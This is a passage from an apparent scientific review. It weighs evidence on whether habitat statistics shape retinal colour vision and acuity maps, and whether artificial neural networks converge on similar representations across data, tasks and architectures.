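New World monkeys allow a more direct test of the benefits of a third type of cone. In most of these species, males have two types and are red-green colour-blind, while most females have three, because the pigment gene responsible is on the X chromosome and males have only one copy. Monkeys in the same troop see the same forest with different receptors, so the statistics of the forest cannot explain why one female has three types of cone and her sister has two. Jacobs (2008) considers such natural variation particularly valuable for understanding primate colour vision. Comparing only females would avoid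 confusing the effects of cone number with those of sex. If females with three types gathered ripe fruit faster than females with two, that would show a benefit of the third type, though not that this benefit was why it originally evolved.

Fruit and forest light are also hard to separate because fruit is part of the forest scene and the same light falls on both. Baden and Osorio point out that researchers can measure the light that natural objects reflect, calculate how each type of cone responds, and often use the noise in an animal's receptors to predict which colours it can tell apart. With this method, a researcher could vary the second pigment between 490 and 565 nanometres, the range open to the inherited gene, and calculate which position makes ripe fruit stand out best from leaves and which transmits the most information about the whole forest. The spacing of the actual pigments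 would be evidence for tasks over scenes, or the reverse, only if those two positions differed.

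## Whether the distribution of acuity follows the habitat

Habitats differ in layout as well as colour. A plain has an unbroken horizon, while in a forest trunks and leaves hide it. If the layout of scenes shapes retinas, the part of the visual field where vision is sharpest should differ in shape between plains and forest animals. Biologists have more species to compare here than for receptive fields or colour opponency. Moore, Kamilar and colleagues report in *A Novel Method for Comparative Analysis of Retinal Specialization Traits* (2012) that maps of cell density exist for about 300 vertebrates.

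### From cell counts to acuity

To map the ganglion cells, a researcher removes the retina, cuts its edges so that it lies flat, and stains it. The researcher then counts the cells in small squares at many sites and draws contour lines through places of equal density.

The peak density gives an estimate of the finest stripes the animal can resolve:

acuity = (√D / 2) × m

Here D is the number of ganglion cells per square millimetre, and m is the number of millimetres of retina that one degree of the scene covers. *Seeing Picasso*, a study of a reef triggerfish, reports a peak of 38,643 cells per square millimetre.

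1. If the cells form a square grid, a line one millimetre long crosses √38,643, or about 197 cells.
2. One cycle of a striped pattern needs at least two cells, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. A millimetre of retina can therefore resolve about 98 cycles.
3. In an eye with a focal length of 4 millimetres, one degree covers 4 × π/180, or 0.07 millimetres. Multiplying 98 by 0.07 gives 6.9 cycles per degree.

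The published estimate for the triggerfish is 6.8, so its focal length must be close to the 4 millimetres assumed here.

Eye size affects acuity as much as cell density does. *Ganglion cells and displaced amacrine cells density in the retina* reports a peak density of only 6,767 cells per square millimetre in the collared peccary, a pig-like mammal of the Americas. If its focal length were 12 millimetres, its acuity would be 8.6 cycles per degree, which is better than the fish's even though its cell density is less than a fifth as high.

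These estimates can be too high, because several ganglion cell types sample each point of the scene and not every cell adds detail. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen, 2016) cites an estimate that the 1.5 million ganglion cells of a human eye provide only about 300,000 separate samples. If the triggerfish also had five cells per sample, its estimated acuity would fall by a factor of √5, to about 3 cycles per degree. Estimates are too low for a fovea, where the retina forms a pit and the ganglion cells lie around it. *FOVEA* notes that their density can drop almost to zero at the centre of the pit, although vision is sharpest there. Maps of the same species can also disagree. An earlier study of the triggerfish found a substantially different density and only part of the band of dense cells that *Seeing Picasso* describes.

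### Streaks, areas and foveae

Biologists sort the dense regions into three main kinds. A visual streak is a horizontal band of densely packed cells, which gives fairly sharp vision along a wide strip of the scene. An area is a round patch in which density rises towards the middle, and one near the centre of the retina is called the area centralis. A fovea is a small pit with very dense cones, surrounded by dense ganglion cells, and usually gives the sharpest vision of the three. A retina can have more than one of these, and many animals have an area within a streak.

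The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. In 88 species, Moore and colleagues measured the position of the dense region, the highest and lowest densities, and how steeply density changed between them. A statistical classifier using these measurements assigned 78% to 80% of land species and 77% to 86% of aquatic species to the kind that the original maps suggested. A comparison that records only "streak" or "area" therefore loses information and depends partly on judgement.

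### The terrain hypothesis

Hughes proposed the best-known link between these shapes and habitat in *The Topography of Vision in Mammals of Contrasting Life Style* (1977). His terrain hypothesis predicts that animals living on open ground, where they can see the horizon, have a streak, and that animals living in enclosed habitats, such as forest, have a central area.

Geometry may explain why so many cells are devoted to the horizon. If an animal's eyes are 1 metre above flat ground, a point on the ground 20 metres away appears 2.9 degrees below the horizon. All the ground beyond that distance fits within the same 2.9 degrees, as does a wolf 1 metre tall standing anywhere on it. A streak aligned with the horizon lets the animal watch this band in many directions at once without moving its eyes. In a forest, other animals may appear above, below or between the trees, so a round area that the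 animal can aim is more useful.

This reasoning combines input statistics with behavioural needs. *Spatial biases in visual feature representation of mouse dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus* describes the hypothesis as saying that visual systems suit the image statistics of their niche, but the streak it explains belongs to grazing animals that scan the horizon for predators. Even a perfect match between streaks and open country would be consistent with either image statistics or behavioural needs as the explanation.

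### Mammals, birds and fish

Kangaroos are a useful comparison because the species are closely related but live in different habitats. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* groups tree kangaroos with cats and primates, which have a central region of high density, and plains kangaroos with rabbits and sheep, which have a streak. But the pademelon, a small wallaby that lives in dense forest, has both a streak and an area centralis.

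The two groups differ in more than terrain. Animals in the first group have forward-facing eyes, and many climb or hunt, while those in the second have eyes on the sides of the head, and many graze. The mouse belongs to neither group. Its cell density is nearly uniform, even though the shape of its receptive fields changes at the horizon.

Several mammals have a streak where the hypothesis does not predict one. The collared peccary lives throughout the Amazon rainforest, yet like the wild pig it has a clear streak with an area inside it. The researchers think that even-toed hoofed mammals share this layout, which suggests inheritance from a common ancestor. The peccary is not decisive evidence against the hypothesis, because it also lives in deserts and open scrub further north. Two burrowing South American rodents are harder to explain. *Selective binocular vision loss in two subterranean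 caviomorph rodents* reports well-developed streaks in the cururo and a tuco-tuco, and an area centralis only in the cururo. Like the cururo's pigment gradient, the streaks may be left over from ancestors that lived above ground.

Body height may matter too. According to *Asymmetric Distributions of Achromatic Bipolar Cells in the Mouse Retina*, the streak is a horizontal band in short animals, but in taller ones it also extends into the upper retina, which views the ground. Height is a plausible explanation for the giraffe, whose eyes are far above the ground, but a weaker one for the peccary, which has a similar extension and stands only about half a metre tall.

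Among birds, the Canada goose is an obvious test case because it feeds in open country, where the terrain hypothesis predicts a horizontal streak. Fernández-Juricic, Moore and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the Terrain Hypothesis*, found that its streak is oblique. *Oblique color vision in an open habitat bird* points out that a tilted streak can cover sky and ground together, or line up with the horizon when the goose moves its head. The hypothesis therefore correctly predicts the band but not its angle, and a map of the retina alone does not show which part of the scene falls on the band.

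The triggerfish fits better. It searches for food on open, flat sea floor, with an uninterrupted view of the line where sand meets water, and it has a complete horizontal streak. A second triggerfish species also has one. Reef fishes without a streak tend to behave in ways that suggest their view of that line is interrupted. However, biologists have usually judged how open a habitat looks from descriptions of the animal's life instead of measuring it, so they could explain away a species that doesn't fit.

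### Dogs with short noses

Selective breeding has changed the distribution of ganglion cells in dogs, whose habitat hardly varies. *Topography of ganglion cells in the dog and wolf retina* (1992) found a pronounced streak in every wolf examined, but either a pronounced or a moderate one in dogs of seven breeds. McGreevy, Grassi and Harman then compared the retinas and skull shapes of 22 dogs in *A Strong Correlation Exists between the Distribution of Retinal Ganglion Cells*. Dogs with shorter, broader skulls tended to have a more pronounced area centralis, and the correlation of 0.687 means that skull shape accounts for a little under half of the variation.

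Evans and McGreevy (2007), in *The Distribution of Ganglion Cells in the Equine Retina*, found a related pattern in a sample of 30 horses. Ganglion cell density in the streak was higher in horses with longer noses.

Breeders presumably chose short-nosed dogs for their looks, but the retina seems to have changed along with the head, perhaps because the same genes affect both or because a differently shaped eye grows differently. This complicates the terrain hypothesis. Long faces, sideways-facing eyes and open country tend to go together in wild grazers, so skull shape could explain some of the match between visual streaks and plains.

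### Allowing for shared ancestry

As with the crane flies, species that inherited a layout from one ancestor may count as only one independent case. Statistical methods correct for this by using a family tree to estimate how similar two species should be through descent alone, then testing whether habitat explains anything more.

Correcting for shared ancestry can change the result a great deal. *Adaptations to light contribute to the ecological niches and evolution* analysed eye size in 2,777 species of bird. Ecological traits such as diet and foraging explained 41% of the variation when the analysis treated species as independent, but only 9% when it included the family tree. The smaller figure may be too low, because related species also tend to share diets and foraging habits, and the method can attribute effects of ecology to ancestry.

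No published study seems to have tested the terrain hypothesis itself in this way, with maps from many species, a measure of how open each habitat is, and a correction for ancestry. Moore and colleagues offered their measurements in 2012 as a tool for such tests. The corrected studies that come closest ask about eye movement and feeding:

- Moore, Tyrrell and colleagues (2017), in *Does retinal configuration make the head and eyes of foveate birds move?*, compared 29 bird species with a single fovea. Birds whose cell density rises more steeply towards the fovea can move their eyes further, and steepness explained 33% of the variation. The link with how often birds move their heads was much weaker. It reached significance in only one of five tests, and then barely.
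- Hofmann and Gebhardt (2023), in *Evolution of the visual system in ray-finned fishes*, placed foveae and eye movements on a family tree of fishes. In one large group, a fovea, eyes that move independently of each other and an enlarged visual region of the brain evolved together at least five times. The tree marks a whole family as having a fovea if one of its species does, so the count is approximate.
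- *Binocular vision and foraging in ducks, geese and swans (Anatidae)* found that the region both eyes see varies with feeding method across 39 species. This concerns the field of view, not where in that field vision is sharpest.

The evidence that remains after correction links the distribution of acuity to how animals move their eyes, not to the terrain they live in.

Ancestry also limits which layouts a lineage has evolved. Foveae are widespread in vertebrates active by day, but among mammals only tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans have them, according to *Niche convergence suggests functionality of the nocturnal fovea*. A hawk and a squirrel can be active in the same wood by day, yet only the hawk has a fovea. Lineages without foveae may still have suitable genes. Joisher, van der Weide and colleagues (2026), in *Gene expression in Anolis sagrei suggests conservation of patterning mechanisms*,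 studied a lizard with two foveae in each eye and found that the patterns of gene activity where the foveae form resemble those in the high-acuity regions of chicks and humans. They suggest that the number of foveae could change when a lineage uses the same programme in a new place.

### Separating the possible causes

Habitat could be related to acuity through at least four causes, which predict different things.

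| Possible cause | What should happen if it dominates |
|---|---|
| Where information lies in the scene | Density follows the measured detail at each height, even in species with different predators and prey |
| Where prey or predators appear | Species that share a habitat differ if they hunt or flee different animals |
| How the eyes move | Species with more mobile eyes have smaller, steeper acute zones in any habitat |
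| Eye size | Species with eyes of similar size have similar distributions, whatever they look at |

Efficient coding depends on the first cause, which biologists have measured least. Gupta and colleagues note that contrast, like brightness, changes less with height in dense forest than in the open. But predicting streaks from such a scene statistic also requires calculating how many cells the retina should devote to each height.

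Birds of prey provide some evidence for the second. Moore and colleagues' 2012 paper cites a finding that hunting species have two foveae in each eye, one central and one on the temple side of the retina, while species that eat carrion have only the central one. This may be because catching a moving animal is harder than finding a dead one, but the two groups may also differ in ancestry.

The link with eye movement could run in either direction, because a small acute zone forces an animal to move its gaze, and an animal that can move its gaze needs only a small zone. What the zone is used for also depends on behaviour. Starlings turn it towards a cat but not towards other starlings, according to the title of *European starlings use their acute vision to check on feline predators*.

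Eye size limits an animal's best acuity, as the peccary and triggerfish show, but it may have less effect on how acuity varies across the retina. In the 29 birds, Moore and colleagues found no significant relationship between eye length and the steepness of the density gradient.

### A model that learns where to look

Animals with mobile eyes usually differ from their relatives in other ways too, so a simulation helps isolate the effect of eye movement. Cheung and colleagues began with the limited number of samples the eye can send. The human retina's 300,000 samples would form a square grid with about 550 on each side. At 120 samples per degree, the finest spacing that the lens makes worthwhile, the grid would cover only about 5 by 5 degrees. Stretched over 150 degrees, it would have one sample every quarter of a degree, too coarse for reading even the largest letters on an optician's chart.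 Uneven sampling is an obvious compromise, and the researchers tested whether a network would learn it.

Each image measured 100 by 100 pixels and contained one handwritten digit among up to 20 fragments of other digits. The network sampled the image through 144 units, each of which took a weighted average of the light in a small round patch. After each of its four glimpses, the network classified the digit and computed the position of the next glimpse. Training penalised wrong classifications at every glimpse, so finding the digit early reduced the total penalty.

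In the simplest version, the units kept their original even grid. In the second, training could also adjust each unit's position within the grid and the size of its patch. The third could shrink or enlarge the whole grid from one glimpse to the next as well. The table gives the percentage of digits that each version misclassified.

| Version | Digits of one size | Digits of varied size |
|---|---|---|
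| Moves an even grid | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Moves a learned grid | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| Moves and zooms a learned grid | 4.0% | 24.1% |

The second version developed something like a fovea, with small, closely spaced patches in the middle and larger, sparser ones towards the edge. This difference grew when the digits varied in size, and mostly disappeared in the version that could zoom. A zooming eye can spread an even grid over the whole scene to find the digit and then shrink the grid to read it, so it has little need for a permanent fine centre.

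The digit was equally likely to appear anywhere in the scenes, so the reason to favour the middle of the grid came from the network's gaze, which kept bringing the digit there. With the same images and number of units, the ability to zoom changed the best layout. This means that we cannot predict the distribution of an animal's acuity from the statistics of its habitat unless we also know how its eyes move.

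The drop in errors may come partly from wider coverage rather than from the fovea, because the even grid initially covered only the central part of the image, while the learned grid spread out to cover all of it. All three versions could move their gaze, so the experiment does not show what an eye that cannot move would learn. The images also had no horizon, so the experiment could not test the terrain hypothesis.

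Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, studied how acuity affects gaze. They gave a model human-like vision, sharp in the centre and blurred around it, and trained it to understand scenes. The model learned to look first towards the centre of a picture and then at people, text and objects that someone was holding or looking at, much as humans do. Models with better or worse peripheral vision predicted human gaze less accurately, as did models trained to search or to classify scenes. The distribution of acuity therefore affects where an eye looks, even though the best distribution also depends on where the eye looks.

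### Simulated animals with different tasks

In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) simulated the evolution of eyes. Every population began with an animal that had one eye with a single photoreceptor and a 45-degree field of view. Mutations could add or remove photoreceptors and eyes, and move the eyes around the head. Each animal then learned its task from scratch by trial and error, and the next generation came from the most successful designs.

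*What if eye...?* reports five runs of each of two tasks, with different random starting points. In the first task, the animals had to travel through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls. They evolved seven eyes spread widely around the body, each with four photoreceptors. In the second, they had to pick out a "food" sphere from similar-looking spheres in an open space. They evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each, which gave them sharper vision ahead but no view to the sides.

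The researchers describe this as the effect of changing the task alone, but the scenes also differed. One group saw striped walls at close range, and the other saw distant patterned spheres. The starting eye, the kinds of mutation and the method of learning were nearly the same. Because the maze was essentially flat, the researchers let photoreceptors there multiply only along the width of the eye, which helps to explain why those eyes had a single row of four. The animals evolved whole eyes with regular grids, not retinas with dense and sparse regions, so neither a streak nor a fovea could form.

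The result conflicts with a simple reading of the terrain hypothesis. The enclosed maze produced a wide view with low acuity, and the open space produced a narrow view with high acuity.

A second experiment shows that optics also limit acuity. The researchers kept the two forward-facing eyes and let only the pupil evolve. It shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but so dim that performance stopped improving. When the eyes could also evolve a structure that bends light, lenses appeared, and the pupils could widen again without blurring the image. Ganglion cell density therefore sets an upper limit on acuity, which an animal reaches only if its optics form a sharp and bright enough image.

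Separating the effect of the task from that of the scene would take four sets of runs instead of two, with navigation and object choice each tested in both the maze and the open space. Forward-facing eyes would be due to the task if they appeared with object choice even in the maze, and to the scene if they appeared only in the open space. The same simulation could also test Hughes's hypothesis if density were allowed to vary within each eye and the open space were run with and without a visible horizon.

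## Whether the argument carries over to artificial networks

Biologists have to infer most of what shaped a retina, whereas researchers who train an artificial network choose its training data and can record every weight as it changes. Simon and colleagues describe a deep-learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, each of which has a rough counterpart in the history of a retina.

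| Component of a network | What it is | Closest counterpart for a retina |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples from which the network learns | The light that reached the eyes of an animal and its ancestors |
| Task | The objective, a score that training improves | Survival and reproduction, and the behaviours on which they depend |
| Architecture | Layers, widths and connections, which stay the same during training | Inherited cell classes, the optic nerve and the size of the brain |
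| Learning rule | The method for changing the weights, and the weights at the start | Natural selection, which starts from an ancestor's retina, and the effects of light on a developing eye |

On this mapping, a ganglion cell type corresponds to a feature in an early layer of an image network.

### Where the mapping breaks down

The analogy between retinas and artificial networks is weakest for the data. Training does not change the pixel values an image network receives, but evolution changes an animal's receptors along with its neural code. If selection shifts a cone pigment, the correlation between cone signals changes, and on Atick's account so does the best set of ganglion cells. A retina's "training data" are therefore partly a product of the evolution they are supposed to explain. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces before the network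 receives it. Two models with different tokenisers get different inputs from the same book, as a bee and a person do from the same meadow. But developers normally choose the tokeniser before training starts, and training does not change it.

Comparing inherited structure to a network's architecture raises a similar problem. Training changes a network's weights but not its layers, whereas selection can change the number of cells, the mix of cell types and the size of the brain. Inherited structure behaves like a fixed architecture when we compare two mice, but evolution produced that structure over 500 million years. The simulated evolution of eyes described earlier is a better model of this than ordinary training, because mutation changed the eyes while each animal learned its task.

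A new niche also changes several things at once. When a lineage moves from day to night, its scenes, photon noise, prey and predators all change, so comparing species cannot separate the effects of each. Network experiments can, because an experimenter can swap a network's images and keep everything else the same.

Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight, so a feature that improves the score slightly can grow steadily. Natural selection, by contrast, acts on whole animals through their number of offspring, and chance can eliminate a slightly useful cell type. A feature's absence from a retina is therefore weaker evidence that the feature is useless than its absence from a network.

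Two retinas may share a cell type because both inherited it. Networks are better evidence in this respect, because two networks that start from independent random weights cannot share a feature through inheritance. But many current models do have a common ancestor, because developers often build new models from the trained weights of old ones.

### What diverging retinas leave open

Even a perfect mapping would leave a gap in the argument. Three simple rules could determine which features a system develops, if its task stays the same:

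| Rule | Change only the inputs | Change only the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone determine the features | Features change | Features stay the same |
| Architecture alone determines the features | Features stay the same | Features change |
| Both matter | Features change | Features change |

Comparing related animals that live in different light tests only the middle column, so it can rule out the second rule but cannot separate the first from the third. The claim that networks share features because they share data, whatever their architecture, requires the first rule, so it needs evidence from the last column. Experiments on small networks already cover both columns. The colour autoencoder's features changed with its scenes, and the features of the model retinas in the bottleneck study changed with the width of their output.

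Training data and architecture both have some effect, so the question is how large each effect is. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, and two networks that differ only in their random starting weights score 0.9. If two networks trained on different data score 0.6, and two with different architectures score 0.8, data appear to matter more. But a smaller change of data, such as from one collection of holiday photographs to another, might give a score of 0.85 and reverse the order. Because differences between data sets and differences between architectures have no common unit, the claim that data matter more than architecture can be true only for a stated range of each.

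### Changing the data and the task

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much two networks had in common. They used an image classifier (ResNet-18), an image autoencoder and a small language model (nanoGPT). Their main measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA. To calculate it, researchers show both networks the same inputs and work out, for each network, how alike its responses are to every pair of inputs. This gives one table per network, K and L. After centring the tables by subtracting averages,

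CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern, even if no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

In the first experiment, the proportion of training examples that the two networks shared ranged from none to all. Similarity rose with this proportion across networks and data sets, with a few exceptions among the autoencoders. But the experiment does not show what happens when input statistics change, because even networks with no examples in common learned from the same classes of the same collection. The regularities in their inputs were therefore nearly identical, as they would be for two animals that see different trees in the same forest.

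The second experiment is closer to a change of habitat. Li and colleagues varied how many image classes or bodies of text the two networks shared. Similarity again tended to rise as the networks shared more, except when they tested on new images of the same kind the classifiers trained on two of the image collections. Both the inputs and the task changed, as they do in a real change of habitat.

To isolate the effect of the task, the researchers built a set of images that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. All networks saw the same images, but the researchers varied how much the labels of two networks overlapped. With no overlap, one network sorted the images by shape and the other by digit. With partial overlap, each used two properties, one of which they shared. With full overlap, both used all three. The networks' representations were more similar when their labels overlapped more,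 so the task affects the representation even when the images are identical.

The number of classes rose along with the overlap, from 8 in one network and 10 in the other with no overlap to 800 with full overlap. A network that has to distinguish 800 classes must represent more of each image, which could make two networks more alike even if the overlap had no effect. Comparing two networks that both sort by shape alone would test full overlap with only eight classes.

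Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for data alone, 0.566 for task alone and 0.747 when both varied together. The difference between the data and task figures is weak evidence that tasks matter more than data, because the task figure comes from one kind of network, one image collection and three levels of overlap. The study also doesn't show how either factor compares with architecture, because the researchers deliberately compared only networks of the same architecture to avoid adding another cause.

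In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) altered the input statistics more directly. They trained networks with different kinds and strengths of data augmentation, which means changing the training images, for example by rotating them, cropping them or adding noise. They then showed every network the same 10,000 unaltered images and treated each network's responses as a cloud of points, one for each image. To compare two networks, they gave the clouds the same centre and overall size, rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measured the angle that remained between them.

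As the augmentation became stronger, the representation moved along an orderly path. Different kinds of augmentation moved it in different directions, and the researchers could estimate how much noise a network had been trained with from its responses to clean images. They also compared the size of these changes with the difference made by a new set of random starting weights. Weak noise added to patches of the images changed the representation about as much as new starting weights did, but above a noise level of about 0.2, the augmentation had the larger effect.

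This is good evidence for the retinal half of the argument, since the structure stayed the same while the inputs changed. He and colleagues found similar orderly paths in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, an architecture in which each part of the input can draw directly on the other parts. But similar paths do not mean that the same augmentation brings all four networks to the same representation. Augmentation also changes the task slightly, because a network that must give a rotated truck the same label as an upright one learns to ignore rotation.

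In the closest parallel to moving an animal to a new habitat, an earlier study by Francl and McDermott (2022) trained networks to locate sounds that reached simulated human ears in virtual rooms. Networks trained with natural sounds, echoes and background noise reproduced many characteristics of human hearing, including a bias towards the start of a sound, which is useful because the direct sound arrives before its echoes. Networks trained without echoes, noise or natural sounds were less like human listeners. The task was always to locate sounds, so the acoustic surroundings caused the difference. However, the study compared the networks with humans on performance, not on individual features.

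### Changing the architecture

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, call architectural family the primary predictor of similarity between networks, which seems to contradict the data explanation. They used 5,000 small photographs to compare convolutional networks, vision transformers and models that connect images with text. All the models outside the convolutional group were transformers. The transformers resembled one another, the convolutional networks formed a looser group, and similarity between the two groups was low.

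The comparison used existing models, however, and did not match their training data. Some of the convolutional networks learned from labelled photographs. Among the transformers, CLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv2 from unlabelled ones. Some of the transformers also share training data. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP network, so that part of it learned from the same images and captions as the CLIP model in the comparison. Like the crane flies, these models may not be independent cases.

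Still, data alone does not easily explain the result. DeiT, a small transformer, learned from the same labelled photographs as the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. If DeiT is more similar to CLIP than to those networks, as Sirikova and Chan's general finding implies, then architecture mattered more in that comparison than a large difference in data and task. A stronger test would train a convolutional network and a transformer from scratch on each of two image collections, with the same objective and several sets of starting weights.

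Comparisons with untrained networks appear to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared eight varied image models using a measure that combines CKA with nearest neighbours. The trained image-recognition models were substantially similar to one another, but randomly initialised copies of the same architectures scored below 0.01. Chen and colleagues conclude that the similarity comes from learning, not from the architectures' built-in tendencies.

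The control shows that architecture alone does not produce the similarity, but architecture may still influence what a network learns once training begins. A low score before training is evidence against the second rule in the table but does not affect the third.

The best evidence for the first rule comes from artificial sequences. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) describes transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, all trained to predict the next symbol in the same random processes. Recurrent networks differ greatly from transformers because they read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Yet all four architectures learned essentially the same geometry, which was absent in untrained networks.

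A simple case suggests why the networks converged. Suppose someone has chosen either a fair coin or a biased one and is tossing it repeatedly. To predict the next toss as well as possible, an observer needs only the probability, given the tosses so far, that the coin is biased. Each sequence of tosses therefore has one correct belief about the coin, and any network that predicts well needs something equivalent to it. The researchers also used a linear fit to look in the networks' activity for geometries of belief that their theory had specified. A good fit shows that the expected information is present, but the networks could still differ in how they calculate it and in what else they represent.

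Results for natural language are less uniform. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models that process each word using only the words before it with a fourth, FLAN-T5, whose encoder also uses the words after it. In the middle layers, CKA similarity was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the first three models, but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so architecture is not the only possible cause. A second measure, based on which inputs each network treats as most alike, gave inconclusive evidence that architecture predicts similarity.

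*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers with state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a summary of fixed size. State-space models spread their activity evenly over many directions, while transformers have one dominant direction. Similarity between the two was high within a single relation of meaning, such as that between countries and their capitals, but low across general text. The similarity within relations appeared early in training, before the overall geometry had settled.

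### Single features and circuits

Most of these studies compare whole layers. The universality hypothesis is about features, so a direct test should check whether a particular feature in one network has a counterpart in another. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, attempted this with two small language models, the state-space model Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m. Both models were trained on versions of the same large text collection and use the same tokeniser.

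The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They ran 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia through both models and noted where each feature was active. For each Mamba feature, they then found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard score:

J = (tokens where both features are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

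Nagaraj and colleagues classed 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features as aligned, because their best scores were above 0.35. The evidence for near-complete universality is much weaker than this count suggests, because the highest score for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means that each is active on only 58% of the tokens where the other is. They also chose the cut-offs after seeing the range of scores.

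Nagaraj and colleagues also had no baseline for chance, which they leave to later work. A Pythia feature that was active on every token would score 0.38 against any Mamba feature active on 38% of tokens, although the two would have no meaningful connection. Nearly all the best scores lie between 0.35 and 0.41, which is suspicious because if the matches were real, we would expect some features to correspond closely and others hardly at all. Nagaraj and colleagues cite a concurrent study of Mamba and Pythia that used correlations instead of Jaccard scores and also found broad alignment.

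One of the few features that diverged could show an effect of architecture. A Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school grades, while its closest Pythia partner responded only to line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed-size summary forces it to combine unrelated items. The cause could also be that Mamba's autoencoder had fewer features than Pythia's (12,288 versus 32,768), since a smaller set may have to combine more things in each feature. Repeating the comparison with autoencoders of equal size would help to distinguish these explanations.

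Networks can also differ in how they combine features into circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used a task in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of many sizes share a different one.

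Sun and Toneva tested whether they could detect this difference without first working out the circuits. They made variants of each model by altering parts that the task does not use, so the variants should follow the same procedure as the original. They then compared each model with its own variants and with the other model. A score of 1 meant that the two models being compared had indistinguishable representations. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers that predict the next word, so sharing a broad architecture and objective did not give them the same circuit. The families learned from different text and differ in details of design, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

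In a second test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They turned each program into 100 transformers, all more than 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This shows that the same inputs and task can have very different solutions, but it doesn't show that training would find them, because Sun and Toneva wrote the programs by hand.

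### Similar answers from dissimilar representations

Training can also produce different representations when the data, task and architecture are all the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes standard classifiers and language models. Such a model turns an input x into a vector f(x), gives each possible answer y a vector g(y), and calculates

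p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum covers all possible answers y′. An earlier theorem says that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough, their representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation. This would seem to support universality, since two models that learned the same data perfectly would have to agree. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. The construction has three steps.

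1. Give all the answer vectors in the first model the same length, ρ, and different directions.
2. Build a second model by exchanging the directions of some answers. Move the input vectors to match, so that each input still points towards its own answer.
3. Increase ρ in both models. The probability of the favoured answer approaches 1, so the outputs become almost identical. The input vectors stay where they were, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other.

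In a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. (The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical.) The correlation between the models' representations stayed at or below 0.001 throughout.

The construction works because the outputs reveal little about unlikely answers. Two models might both give a picture of a truck a 99.9% chance of being a truck, with one giving almost all the rest to "automobile" and the other to "horse". Their answers are nearly the same, but the first model represents trucks close to cars and the second close to horses.

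Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same image classifier repeatedly from different starting weights. One version placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their outputs were not as close as those in the theorem, so the example supports only the weaker point that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. The researchers had also restricted the final representation to two dimensions, which left little room to place each class near all the classes it resembled.

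In another experiment, small networks were trained to classify points by their angle from an axis, and wider networks learned more similar representations. If this holds generally, the size of a network affects how far shared data lead to shared features, so architecture matters even when the evidence favours universality. Biologists face a related problem, because two animals may find food equally well with quite different ganglion cells, and measuring only their success would not reveal the difference.

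### How the measure can change the verdict

The best-known claim about convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe it as the view that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some are trained on images and others on text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. This is broader than the claim that networks share features because they share training data, since it also covers networks trained on different data from the same world, such as captions and photographs.

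The evidence depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between better performance and greater similarity holds only for one type of measure, which compares nearest neighbours. For each input, this measure finds the *k* other inputs that each network responds to most similarly, then counts how many of them the two networks share. It ignores how more distant inputs are arranged, whereas CKA takes every pair of inputs into account.

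Gröger and colleagues identify two ways raw scores can mislead. The first is width, the number of values in a representation. With *n* test inputs and a width of *d*, the CKA of two unrelated representations rises roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, so wider networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common. The chance level for the overlap between sets of *k* nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width, which is 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs.

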